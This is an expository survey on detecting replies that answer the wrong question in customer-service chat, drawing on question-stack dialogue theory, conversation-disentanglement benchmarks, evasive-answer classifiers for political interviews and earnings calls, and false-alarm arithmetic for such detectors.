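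The researchers rescored 545 responses under different questions. The average score was 3.11 under the original questions, 2.38 under other questions about the same skill and 1.69 under questions about a different skill. Scores fell about half as much when the new question was about the same skill. The researchers expected this difference because the system checks for the same features in answers to all questions about one skill.

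Responses to a related question still often look acceptable. At least 150 of the 545 responses scored below 2.38 under their own question, so no cutoff near that score could separate weak answers to the right question from good answers to the wrong one. Adding a generic sentence about approaching the situation respectfully and without judgment also raised the average score slightly, from 3.11 to 3.28.

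## Tracking open questions and linking replies to them

A detector needs a list of the customer's questions, with the target identified, to recognize that a reply answers the refund question instead of the kettle question. The method described earlier, which compares how probable the reply is under each question, assumes this list already exists. A program can build the list by adding each question when somebody asks it and removing it when somebody answers it.

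### A stack of questions

Roberts models the open questions as a stack. When the participants accept a question, they add it to the top. When they answer it or find that they can't, they remove it, and the one beneath becomes the question under discussion again. In one example, the speakers want to know who ate what, and the only people are Hilary and Robin and the only foods are bagels and tofu. They put "What did Hilary eat?" on top of "Who ate what?", and "Did Hilary eat bagels?" on top of that. When the answer is yes, they remove the bagel question. After another yes about tofu, they know everything Hilary ate, so they remove "What did Hilary eat?" too. They repeat the steps for Robin, which empties the stack.

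A complete answer to any question on the stack must at least partly answer those below it. The bagel question passes this test, but the shop's questions don't, because knowing the date of the refund doesn't help with the date of the kettle. Roberts would treat a customer who asks all three questions at once as announcing a plan for answering some broader question, such as "What is happening with my account?" The participants then take up the three one at a time, so only one of them is on the stack at any moment, although the customer is waiting for all three answers.

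Jonathan Ginzburg developed a similar theory at about the same time, but he orders the open questions only partially. One can take priority over another while two others rank equally, which suits the shop better. Staffan Larsson's doctoral thesis, *Issue-Based Dialogue Management* (2002), turned Ginzburg's ideas into working software.

In a conference paper from the same year, *Issues Under Negotiation*, Larsson keeps two lists. The first holds the questions that a speaker can currently answer with a fragment, such as "on Friday". The second holds the issues still under negotiation, each with the answers proposed so far. This second list is an "open stack", meaning the program can inspect and delete items below the top. When a customer returns to an earlier question, the program can therefore move it to the top without first settling the questions above it.

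Larsson also separates proposing an answer from accepting one. In his travel-agency example, the system offers flights at 7:45 and 12:00. It records both as possible answers to the question of which flight the customer wants, and closes the question only when the customer chooses. A shop's program could likewise record "by Friday" as a proposed answer without immediately closing the question.

### How a question opens and closes

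Systems of this kind run on update rules, each with conditions to check and changes to make when the conditions hold. Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025), in *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs*, rebuilt one of Larsson's systems with current software tools. In their example, a user wants to know which room a lecture is in:

1. The user asks, and the program puts the question on the stack.
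2. The program looks up its plan for such questions, which requires the course and the day. It asks about each, and each new question goes on top.
3. The user replies. The program combines a fragment like "Tuesday" with the question on top to make a full statement, and records it.
4. The program removes the question that the statement has settled.
5. Once it has both facts, the program consults its database and answers the original question.

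The original question stays on the stack during a detour, so the program can return to it. Maraev and colleagues suggest using language models to write the plans in advance and to interpret what users say, while the rules control the dialogue. They have not yet evaluated the system empirically.

People also answer questions that nobody has asked. In a dialogue reported by Larsson, Ljunglöf and colleagues, in *GoDiS*, a travel agent asks which month the customer wants to go. The customer gives a date in early April and adds, "as cheap as possible". GoDiS, a prototype travel-agency system, deals with such remarks through question accommodation. It finds a question that the remark would answer and adds it to the stack as if someone had asked it. The rule applies when all of these hold:

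- The user spoke last and gave an answer that the program has not yet used.
- The answer is not a bare yes or no, which would fit too many questions.
- The program's plan contains a question that it was going to ask, and the answer is relevant to that question under a definition written for the subject.

If a customer begins with "flights to Paris", the program has no plan to search yet, so it first looks for a type of task whose questions fit the remark. Some remarks fit nothing, as when a parent asks what time someone will collect Maria from a friend's house and hears "Around 6 p.m. As cheap as possible". The second part makes no sense because price isn't part of any ordinary plan for picking up a child.

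A developer could detect misdirected answers by running this search on the assistant's reply, using the customer's open questions instead of the program's plan. Accommodation normally makes an unexpected reply acceptable by finding a question that it answers. Here, if the reply fits another open question better than the target question, the assistant may have answered the wrong one.

### The refund and the kettle, turn by turn

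Suppose the shop keeps an open stack and the conversation briefly detours to the order number. The questions change as follows.

| Event | Questions still open, top first |
|---|---|
| The customer asks about the refund (A), the kettle (B) and the address (C) | A, B and C, ranked equally |
| The assistant confirms that nobody changed the address | A and B, ranked equally |
| The customer asks about the kettle again | B, A |
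| The assistant asks for the order number (D) | D, B, A |
| The customer gives the number | B, A |

The assistant now replies, "It will arrive by Friday, since banks take three to five working days." A simple program first tries to match the reply to the top question on the list, B. That question needs a date and the reply contains one, so the program records Friday as the kettle's delivery date and closes B, making the same mistake as the customer. Worse, B is no longer on the list, so nothing will prompt the shop to return to it.

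GoDiS would be prone to this error. Larsson and colleagues say GoDiS cannot handle dialogues with more than one referent, meaning more than one thing that a word like "it" could stand for. It stores facts as pairs of a feature and a value, such as "arrival: Friday", which cannot record what is arriving.

A more careful program would also store the item and test the whole reply against every open question before changing the list. The clause about banks fits only A, while B is on top, so the program can detect the mismatch. It can then keep B open, record Friday as a proposed answer to A, and tell the assistant that it answered A instead of B. This is more useful than a low score because it identifies what to correct. Without the clause about banks, though, the program would have no evidence that the reply answers A rather than B.

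### Finding the parent of a message in group chat

Larsson's systems depend on hand-written definitions of what counts as an answer. Research on group chat offers a way to learn the connections between messages from examples. In a busy channel, several conversations share one stream of messages, and separating them is called conversation disentanglement. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, in which a program first links each message to an earlier one or marks it as the start of a new conversation, then groups the linked messages into threads.

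If $s(i,j)$ is the score for message $i$ being a reply to message $j$, the program can choose

$$\text{parent}(i)=\arg\max_{j\le i}\, s(i,j)$$

where $j=i$ means that the message starts a new conversation. Early systems based the score on shared words, the time between messages, who was speaking and whether a message named somebody. For the second stage, the simplest rule puts two messages in the same thread if a chain of links connects them.

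Progress was slow until Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues (2018) released 77,563 messages with hand-labelled reply links in *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*. Nearly all the messages came from a technical support channel for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The collection was 16 times larger than all earlier public ones combined. Labelling it took about 240 hours, and resolving disagreements took another 15.

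Kummerfeld and colleagues' annotators agreed well on links in the test messages, with a kappa of 0.74. Their F1 for whole conversations was just 49.5 percent, counting as matches only conversations with exactly the same messages. A single link can merge two conversations, so a small disagreement about links can become a large one about conversations. The researchers' model also generally did worse on the samples where annotators agreed less.

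In *Disentangling Approaches to Conversation Disentanglement*, Pal, Leuski and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o without extra training did poorly at sorting chat messages into conversations, and that a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini only matched small models trained from scratch. Takada and Mori (2026), in *Rethinking Dialogue Disentanglement for LLMs via Dialogue-Level Assignment and Subsequent Context*, got much better results by changing the task. For each message in order, their program shows the model the recent messages, already sorted into conversations, and the 50 messages that come next. The model then assigns the current message to one of those conversations or starts a new one.

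The table compares F1 scores, in percent, on the Ubuntu test messages.

| Method | Links | Exact conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Link each message to the one before it | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Kummerfeld and colleagues, one neural network | 72.3 | 36.2 |
| Kummerfeld and colleagues, ten networks voting | 73.5 | 38.0 |
| Pal and colleagues, best reported | 74.4 | 45.3 |
| Takada and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | not reported | 43.2 |
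| Takada and Mori, GPT-4.1 | not reported | 47.5 |
| Takada and Mori, Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 61.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of about 52 is also well above those of the best specialised models. It exceeds the annotators' 49.5 too, but this doesn't make the model better than people, because the annotators' figure compares their separate labels, while the model's compares its output with expert-corrected labels.

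The Qwen result matters to a shop that doesn't want to send customers' messages to another company, because the model runs on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. Takada and colleagues had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, mostly by changing how the chat was laid out. The exact-conversation score rose to 43.2, from 32.7 with the best hand-written prompt. The same prompts often failed to help Gemma 4 12B, so a developer would probably have to repeat the rewriting process for each model.

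These experiments are of limited use to the shop. The newest scores measure whether the model found the right conversation, but the shop needs to know which question a reply belongs to, and it could reasonably count the refund and the kettle as one conversation. The best link score in the table is still only about 74.

Takada and Mori's method also uses later messages, which don't exist yet when an assistant is about to reply. They would help someone reviewing the chat afterwards, especially if the customer's next message was "What has the bank got to do with my kettle?" Even then, adding more later messages doesn't always help. Gemma 3 27B's score fell steadily as the researchers added them, possibly because it mistook them for messages that the current one could be replying to.

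Group chat also offers clues that a two-person conversation lacks. About 48 percent of the messages that Kummerfeld and colleagues studied named the person they were for, and you can often separate the threads by knowing who is talking to whom. That doesn't help in the shop, where every reply goes from the same assistant to the same customer.

Distance is a limited clue to which message a reply answers. In the Ubuntu training data, Takada and colleagues found that 90 percent of replies were within 11 messages of their parent and 99 percent within 49. The parent is therefore almost always among the previous 50 messages, but a program must still choose the right one. Takada and Mori's prompt included the hint that replies are usually close to their parents. They examined the errors of one open model, Qwen3 32B, and found that it often linked short reactions like "it is" to a nearby message,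 regardless of who had written them. They suspect that the hint contributed. The labelling instructions in *EP-Mem* (2026), a study of memory for AI agents in group chats, warn against linking messages only because they are adjacent. The same warning applies to the kettle reply, which comes directly after the question it fails to answer.

### Emails and forum posts that answer several questions

In an email or a forum thread, one message can answer several questions in any order. Forum software usually records which post a reply belongs to, so Kummerfeld and colleagues don't think threaded forums have the same problem as chat. But a link between two posts doesn't show which question in the first post the second one answers. To work that out, a program has to divide both messages into parts and link each passage of the reply to a question.

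Existing chat data contains few examples of replies linked to more than one earlier message. *Findings on Conversation Disentanglement* (2021) reports that messages in the Ubuntu test set have an average of 1.04 parents. If every message has at least one parent, counting a message that starts a conversation as its own, then at most about one in 25 has more than one. The instructions in *EP-Mem* allow no more than one parent per message, so an annotator who followed them could link an email that answered several questions to only one of them.

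*Findings on Conversation Disentanglement* also investigates a technique that could help, which is to choose the parents of several messages together instead of one at a time. Suppose the shop's customer asks the three questions by email, and a program gives each passage of the reply these made-up scores:

| Passage in the reply | A: refund | B: kettle | C: address |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody has touched your account details." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
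| "Friday, if your bank is quick." | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| "The other should be with you on Thursday." | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

If the program chooses the best question for each passage separately, it links the last two passages to the refund, and the kettle question appears unanswered. If each question can have only one passage, the program picks the combination with the highest total. Linking Friday to the refund and Thursday to the kettle adds 1.3, while the reverse adds 1.0, so the program finds the right pairing.

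The restriction can also hide a missing answer. If the last passage were "It left us on Tuesday", it would probably be about the refund too, but a program that had to match every question to a passage would assign it to the question about the kettle. The program must therefore be able to leave a question unmatched and to assign two passages to one question.

*Steps towards Multi-Party Dialogue Management*, a thesis that extends Larsson's approach to several participants, distinguishes questions that each member of a group must answer from those that the group answers together. If someone asks five colleagues whether they can come on Saturday, the question stays open until all five have answered, whereas one correct reply is enough to close a question about where the meeting is.

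### Where the record goes wrong

Many questions are implicit. A customer who writes "I'm only at home on Thursday" probably wants to know whether the kettle will come that day. Roberts allows for such questions, which hearers reconstruct from context and from stress in speech. "The KETTLE comes on Thursday" suggests the question "What comes on Thursday?", while "The kettle comes on THURSDAY" suggests "When does the kettle come?" Written chat usually doesn't show stress. A program can ask a language model to guess the implicit questions, but a wrong guess adds a question to the list that nobody wants answered.

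A strict relevance rule would also cause false alarms. *Discourse-level information structure and the challenge of metadiscursives* argues that Roberts's theory makes wrong predictions about a class of remarks the paper calls metadiscursives. As the name suggests, these probably include remarks about the conversation itself. For example, "Let me deal with the refund first" doesn't answer the kettle question, but it is a reasonable thing to say, and the program should leave both questions open without raising an alarm.

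Errors also build up, because each update starts from the list that the last one produced. If a program handles each turn correctly 98 percent of the time, with independent errors and no corrections, the chance that it makes no mistake in 20 turns is

$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

Closing a question too early is particularly harmful because the program may never check it again. Missing a question entirely has the same effect. Kummerfeld and colleagues examined a popular collection of Ubuntu conversations that other researchers had extracted with simple rules. In 47 percent of them, the first message was not the real start of the conversation, which is usually the question that the rest of the conversation tries to resolve.

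Even a correct reply link doesn't show that the question was answered. Kummerfeld and colleagues told their annotators to link each message to whatever it was a response to. An annotator following that instruction would reasonably link the kettle reply to the customer's latest message, which prompted it. A detector therefore needs two links for each reply, one to the message that prompted it and one to the question its content answers. For the kettle reply, the first link leads to B and the second to A. Training on the Ubuntu data teaches a model to find only the link to the prompting message.

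## Classifiers trained on evasive answers

Another way to detect misdirected answers is to train a model on examples that people have labelled. Each example contains a question, an answer and a judgement of how well the answer responds, so the model needs the target question but not a list of the other open questions. Most of the available labels are for answers by politicians and company executives, who often have reasons to avoid a question.

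### Presidents' answers, one question at a time

*I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) uses 287 interviews that four US presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden, gave between 2006 and 2023. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split each question into parts and summarize what the president said about each part. Three annotators then compared the split version with the transcript, corrected it, and labelled the answer to each part separately. This produced 3,445 question-answer pairs.

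The splitting worked fairly well. Of all the sub-questions, the annotators accepted 91.4 percent, rejected 7.3 percent because nobody had asked those questions, and added 1.3 percent that ChatGPT had missed. To check that the annotators were reading the transcripts, the researchers slipped in 31 false summaries, each written to suggest a wrong label. No annotator chose the suggested label more than 8 percent of the time.

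The labels have two levels. Annotators chose one of nine, and each of the nine belongs to one of three broader groups.

| Group | Label | What the answer does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information as requested | 1,051 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information without stating it | 488 |
| Ambivalent | General | Is too unspecific | 386 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only part of the information | 79 |
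| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | 704 |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the subject, then makes a different point | 381 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | Refuses | 145 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Admits to not knowing | 119 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | 92 |

The labels Dodging and Deflection are the closest to a misdirected answer and together cover 31 percent of the pairs, but neither requires the speaker to answer a different question. The annotators' guide illustrates Dodging with the reply "We are late" to the question "Do you like my new dress?" Its example of Deflection is a person who is asked about eating the last piece of pie and praises the chocolate chips in the dough. If a president answers the first part of a question and forgets the second, the second part would presumably also be labeled Dodging,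 although the president only omitted it.

Thomas and colleagues drew on an older scheme by the political psychologists Bull and Strawson, which has a category for repeating the answer to the previous question. This is one kind of misdirected answer. Thomas and colleagues condensed such schemes to avoid labels with very few examples, and none of their nine labels preserves the category.

All three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs, which became the test set. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was 0.64 for the three groups and 0.48 for the nine labels. The latter is close to the 0.49 that Cruz Blandón and colleagues found with seven answer types in ordinary conversation. The annotators almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (0.97), but had much more trouble separating General from Implicit (0.43) and General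 from Deflection (0.56).

### The 2026 competition

The dataset became the basis of CLARITY, a task at SemEval 2026. SemEval is a yearly event where research teams compete on the same language data. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, report that 41 teams competed to predict the three groups and 33 to predict the nine labels. The final test used 237 new pairs from 43 interviews. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

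| System | Three groups | Nine labels |
|---|---|---|
| TeleAI, first in both contests | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| moswisarut, second on nine labels | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Best results from small trained classifiers alone | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Organisers' revised baseline | 0.82 | 0.57 |

TeleAI's system prompts a language model in stages:

1. The model decides whether the answer is a refusal, an admission of ignorance, a request for clarification or something else, and states its confidence.
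2. If it chose one of the first three without high confidence, it looks again, with a prompt that explains which labels people tend to confuse and gives borderline examples.
3. If it chose "something else", it picks one of the remaining six labels with the help of a similar prompt.

The system then infers the broader group from the chosen label. This approach also helped several other leading teams. The runner-up on the nine-label task used a small trained model to list the five most likely labels, then prompted a large language model to choose among them.

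These scores are generous, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched either of the two annotators who labelled each pair. In an early version of their report, Thomas and colleagues wrote that TeleAI had only matched the baseline of 0.68 on nine labels, but that number appears to be the 2024 model's score on the three groups. That model scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on nine labels, depending on which of the 2024 paper's tables one uses. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, give the revised baselines shown above, which put TeleAI well ahead.

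### Dodges that look like answers

The average scores hide poor results on the labels that matter most here. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's best system on the public test set used Grok-4-Fast, a commercial model, with nine labelled examples in its prompt. Their published figures imply that it labelled only 12 of 308 answers as Dodging. Ten of those labels were correct, so it found 10 of the 54 dodges that annotators had identified. It labelled 14 of the 54 as Implicit, which means that the president hinted at an answer, 12 as General and 11 as Deflection. Flagging every answer labelled Dodging or Deflection would still have missed 33 of the 54.

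The model also labelled 42 percent of the truly implicit answers as Explicit. The researchers conclude that it often treated an answer as direct just because it was on topic. That would be a serious weakness in the shop, where the refund is on topic.

After training on the labelled pairs, the best model from 2024, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, caught 68 percent of dodges, compared with 19 percent for Grok on nearly the same test answers. It probably learned where these annotators draw the line from the 563 dodges in its training data. But it also raised more false alarms, and only 53 percent of the answers it labelled Dodging were dodges. So supervised training may help more with this label than the competition's overall ranking suggests.

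Multi-part questions made the task harder for models but not for people. When Llama predicted the nine labels and the researchers converted them to the three groups, its macro-F1 was 0.76 on single questions and 0.62 on multi-part ones. Annotators' agreement differed by only 0.03 between the two types. The researchers suggest that models have trouble matching passages of a long answer to parts of the question. However, Llama's accuracy fell only from 73 to 70 percent, so much of the drop in macro-F1 must come from less common labels.

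A classifier can also label a good answer as evasive because it lacks background knowledge. In one of Thomas and colleagues' examples, someone asks whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and is told that Bernanke is doing a great job. A model without data showing that Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve would not connect the answer to the question. A shop's classifier could make the same mistake with "DHL has it down for Thursday" if it had no data on which courier was carrying the kettle.

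### Earnings calls

Company executives answer analysts' questions in regular earnings calls, which provide far more text than presidential interviews. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) built *EvasionBench* from 22.7 million question-answer pairs, with a training set of 84,000 and a test set of 1,000. They label answers as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. They had tried five labels, but agreement between annotators was below 0.5.

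Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash separately labelled the training pairs. When they disagreed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. A person labelled the test pairs, and a second person relabelled 100 of them. They agreed on 89 (kappa 0.835), and ten of the eleven disagreements involved the intermediate label.

Ma and colleagues then trained Eva-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Its macro-F1 was 84.9 percent, up from 34.3 before training. Gemini scored 84.6 and Opus 84.4, so the three are effectively tied. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap detector, although a model trained on labels from Gemini and Opus could be expected to behave like them.

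The intermediate label includes both answers about neighbouring topics and hedged answers to the right question. "Fully evasive" covers open refusals and silent changes of subject. A misdirected answer could therefore get either label, and "fully evasive" would not distinguish it from an honest refusal. The presidential labels are more useful in this respect because they keep refusals and admissions of ignorance separate.

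Other collections are smaller or less thoroughly checked. *Detecting Evasive Answers in Financial Q&A* (Al Nuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2025) sorts financial answers into seven types. According to Ma and colleagues, its dataset has 12,000 examples, all labelled by a single language model without human checking. *POLAR* (Ziembicki, Zwierzchowska and colleagues, 2026) extends this work beyond English with a corpus of questions and responses from Polish political radio.

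### From interviews to the shop

The presidential labels describe what an answer provides, not the speaker's motive, so they could in principle apply to a chatbot that makes an honest mistake. The 2024 Llama model also worked on questions and answers from US congressional hearings, whose annotators had used different labels, and was right 81 to 85 percent of the time. But the researchers counted only examples with a single agreed label, which are probably easier, and the setting was still American politics.

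The shop's replies look very different from a politician's deliberate evasions. A politician may speak for several minutes, attack opponents and appeal to general principles, which gives a classifier plenty to learn from. More than a third of the presidential training examples were over 512 tokens long. The kettle reply is short, sounds sincere and gives a date. Ma and colleagues would have left out this exchange, because they excluded any with fewer than 500 characters in the question and answer combined.

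Half of Eva-4B's errors were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, typically because the executive had used cautious words such as "we do expect" or "soon". It also tended to accept specific answers that didn't give the number the analyst wanted. In the shop, a classifier that made the same mistakes might flag "We expect the kettle on Thursday" and accept the confident date for the refund.

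More suitable training data might come from the presidential interviews themselves. A developer could pair a president's answer to one part of a question with another part of the same question. Developers of speaking tests similarly pair genuine responses with the wrong questions, but the parts of one interview question are more like the refund and the kettle. Someone would have to remove passages that answer both parts. The new examples would still sound like presidents, so the developer would also need some from customer service. Language models could write these. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) used Gemini and Claude to produce extra examples of the less common groups.

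Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suggest a separate check for dodges but have not yet tested it. It would determine whether the answer is about the same main thing as the question and gives the kind of information requested. The kettle reply gives a date, as requested, but fails because nothing in it concerns a kettle. "It will arrive on Thursday" doesn't mention a kettle either, so the check would have to work out what "it" refers to.

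### Why most alarms may be false

Like the judges and speaking-test detectors described earlier, even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when the errors it looks for are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of the shop's replies are misdirected, and that a detector catches 80 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the good replies. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are misdirected and the detector catches 16. It also flags 49 of the other 980. Only 16 of its 65 alarms are right, or about a quarter. In general, if a share $b$ of replies is misdirected, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of the good replies, the share of alarms that are right is

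$$\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}$$

The published test results look much better than this because evasive answers are common in the test sets. Dodges make up almost a fifth of the presidential test pairs, and fully evasive answers make up a third of the EvasionBench pairs. In contrast, Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 11 percent of analysts' questions in real calls get non-answers. The table applies the formula to three of the systems, assuming that they catch misdirected answers as often as evasions and that their false-alarm rates stay the same.

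| System and label | Caught | Good replies flagged | Alarms right in the test | Alarms right if 2% are misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Dodging | 68% | 14% | 53% | 9% |
| Grok-4-Fast, Dodging | 19% | 0.8% | 83% | 32% |
| Eva-4B, fully evasive | 92% | 4% | 92% | 33% |

The figures in the Eva-4B row are based on the assumption that the model's precision and recall both equal its F1 score of 92.4 percent for that label. Grok's false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two mistakes.

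Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the minimum score, or threshold, for flagging a reply. Here are three possible thresholds for the same imaginary detector, again for 1,000 replies, 20 of them misdirected.

| Threshold | Misdirected replies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Middle | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Loose | 19 | 147 | 11% |

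The right threshold depends on how long a check takes and how much time a missed error wastes. If a member of staff needs one minute to check an alarm, and an uncaught misdirected answer later leads to ten minutes of phone calls, a check is worthwhile when the reply has more than a 10 percent chance of being misdirected. The shop should apply this test to the alarms that each step adds, which makes the middle threshold the best of the three. Going from strict to middle adds 50 alarms, of which 6, or 12 percent, are right. Going from middle to loose adds 101 alarms, of which only 3 are right, so those extra checks waste time even though 11 percent of all the loose threshold's alarms are right.

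At that threshold, a shop that sends 10,000 replies a day would get 650 alarms, which would take one person almost 11 hours to check. Three in four would be false, and reviewers who learn to expect false alarms may approve replies without reading them closely. They may also overlook real errors, as the debate audiences did. An alarm should therefore show the reviewer the target question beside the reply and, if possible, the question the reply seems to answer instead.

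The shop could also have the assistant reconsider a flagged reply before sending it. A false alarm would then cause a short delay instead of taking up a person's time, so the shop could use a looser threshold. But the assistant might replace a good reply with a worse one, and the shop should first measure how often that happens.

A second detector could also screen the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 correct alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so 84 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. But real detectors tend to fail on the same examples. Only 10.5 percent of Eva-4B's errors were unique to it, and about a third were shared with five or six of the other leading models. A second detector that works differently, such as one that compares how probable the reply is under each open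 question, would probably help more than another classifier trained on similar labels.

All these calculations depend on how many replies are misdirected, which is hard to estimate from the number of alarms. The detector in the first example flags 6.5 percent of replies. If its false-alarm rate were actually 6 percent instead of 5, the same number of alarms would mean that only about 0.7 percent of replies were misdirected, not 2 percent. The shop therefore has to have people read a random sample of replies, including unflagged ones. This is slow because only four of the 935 unflagged replies in the example are misdirected, or about one in 230.
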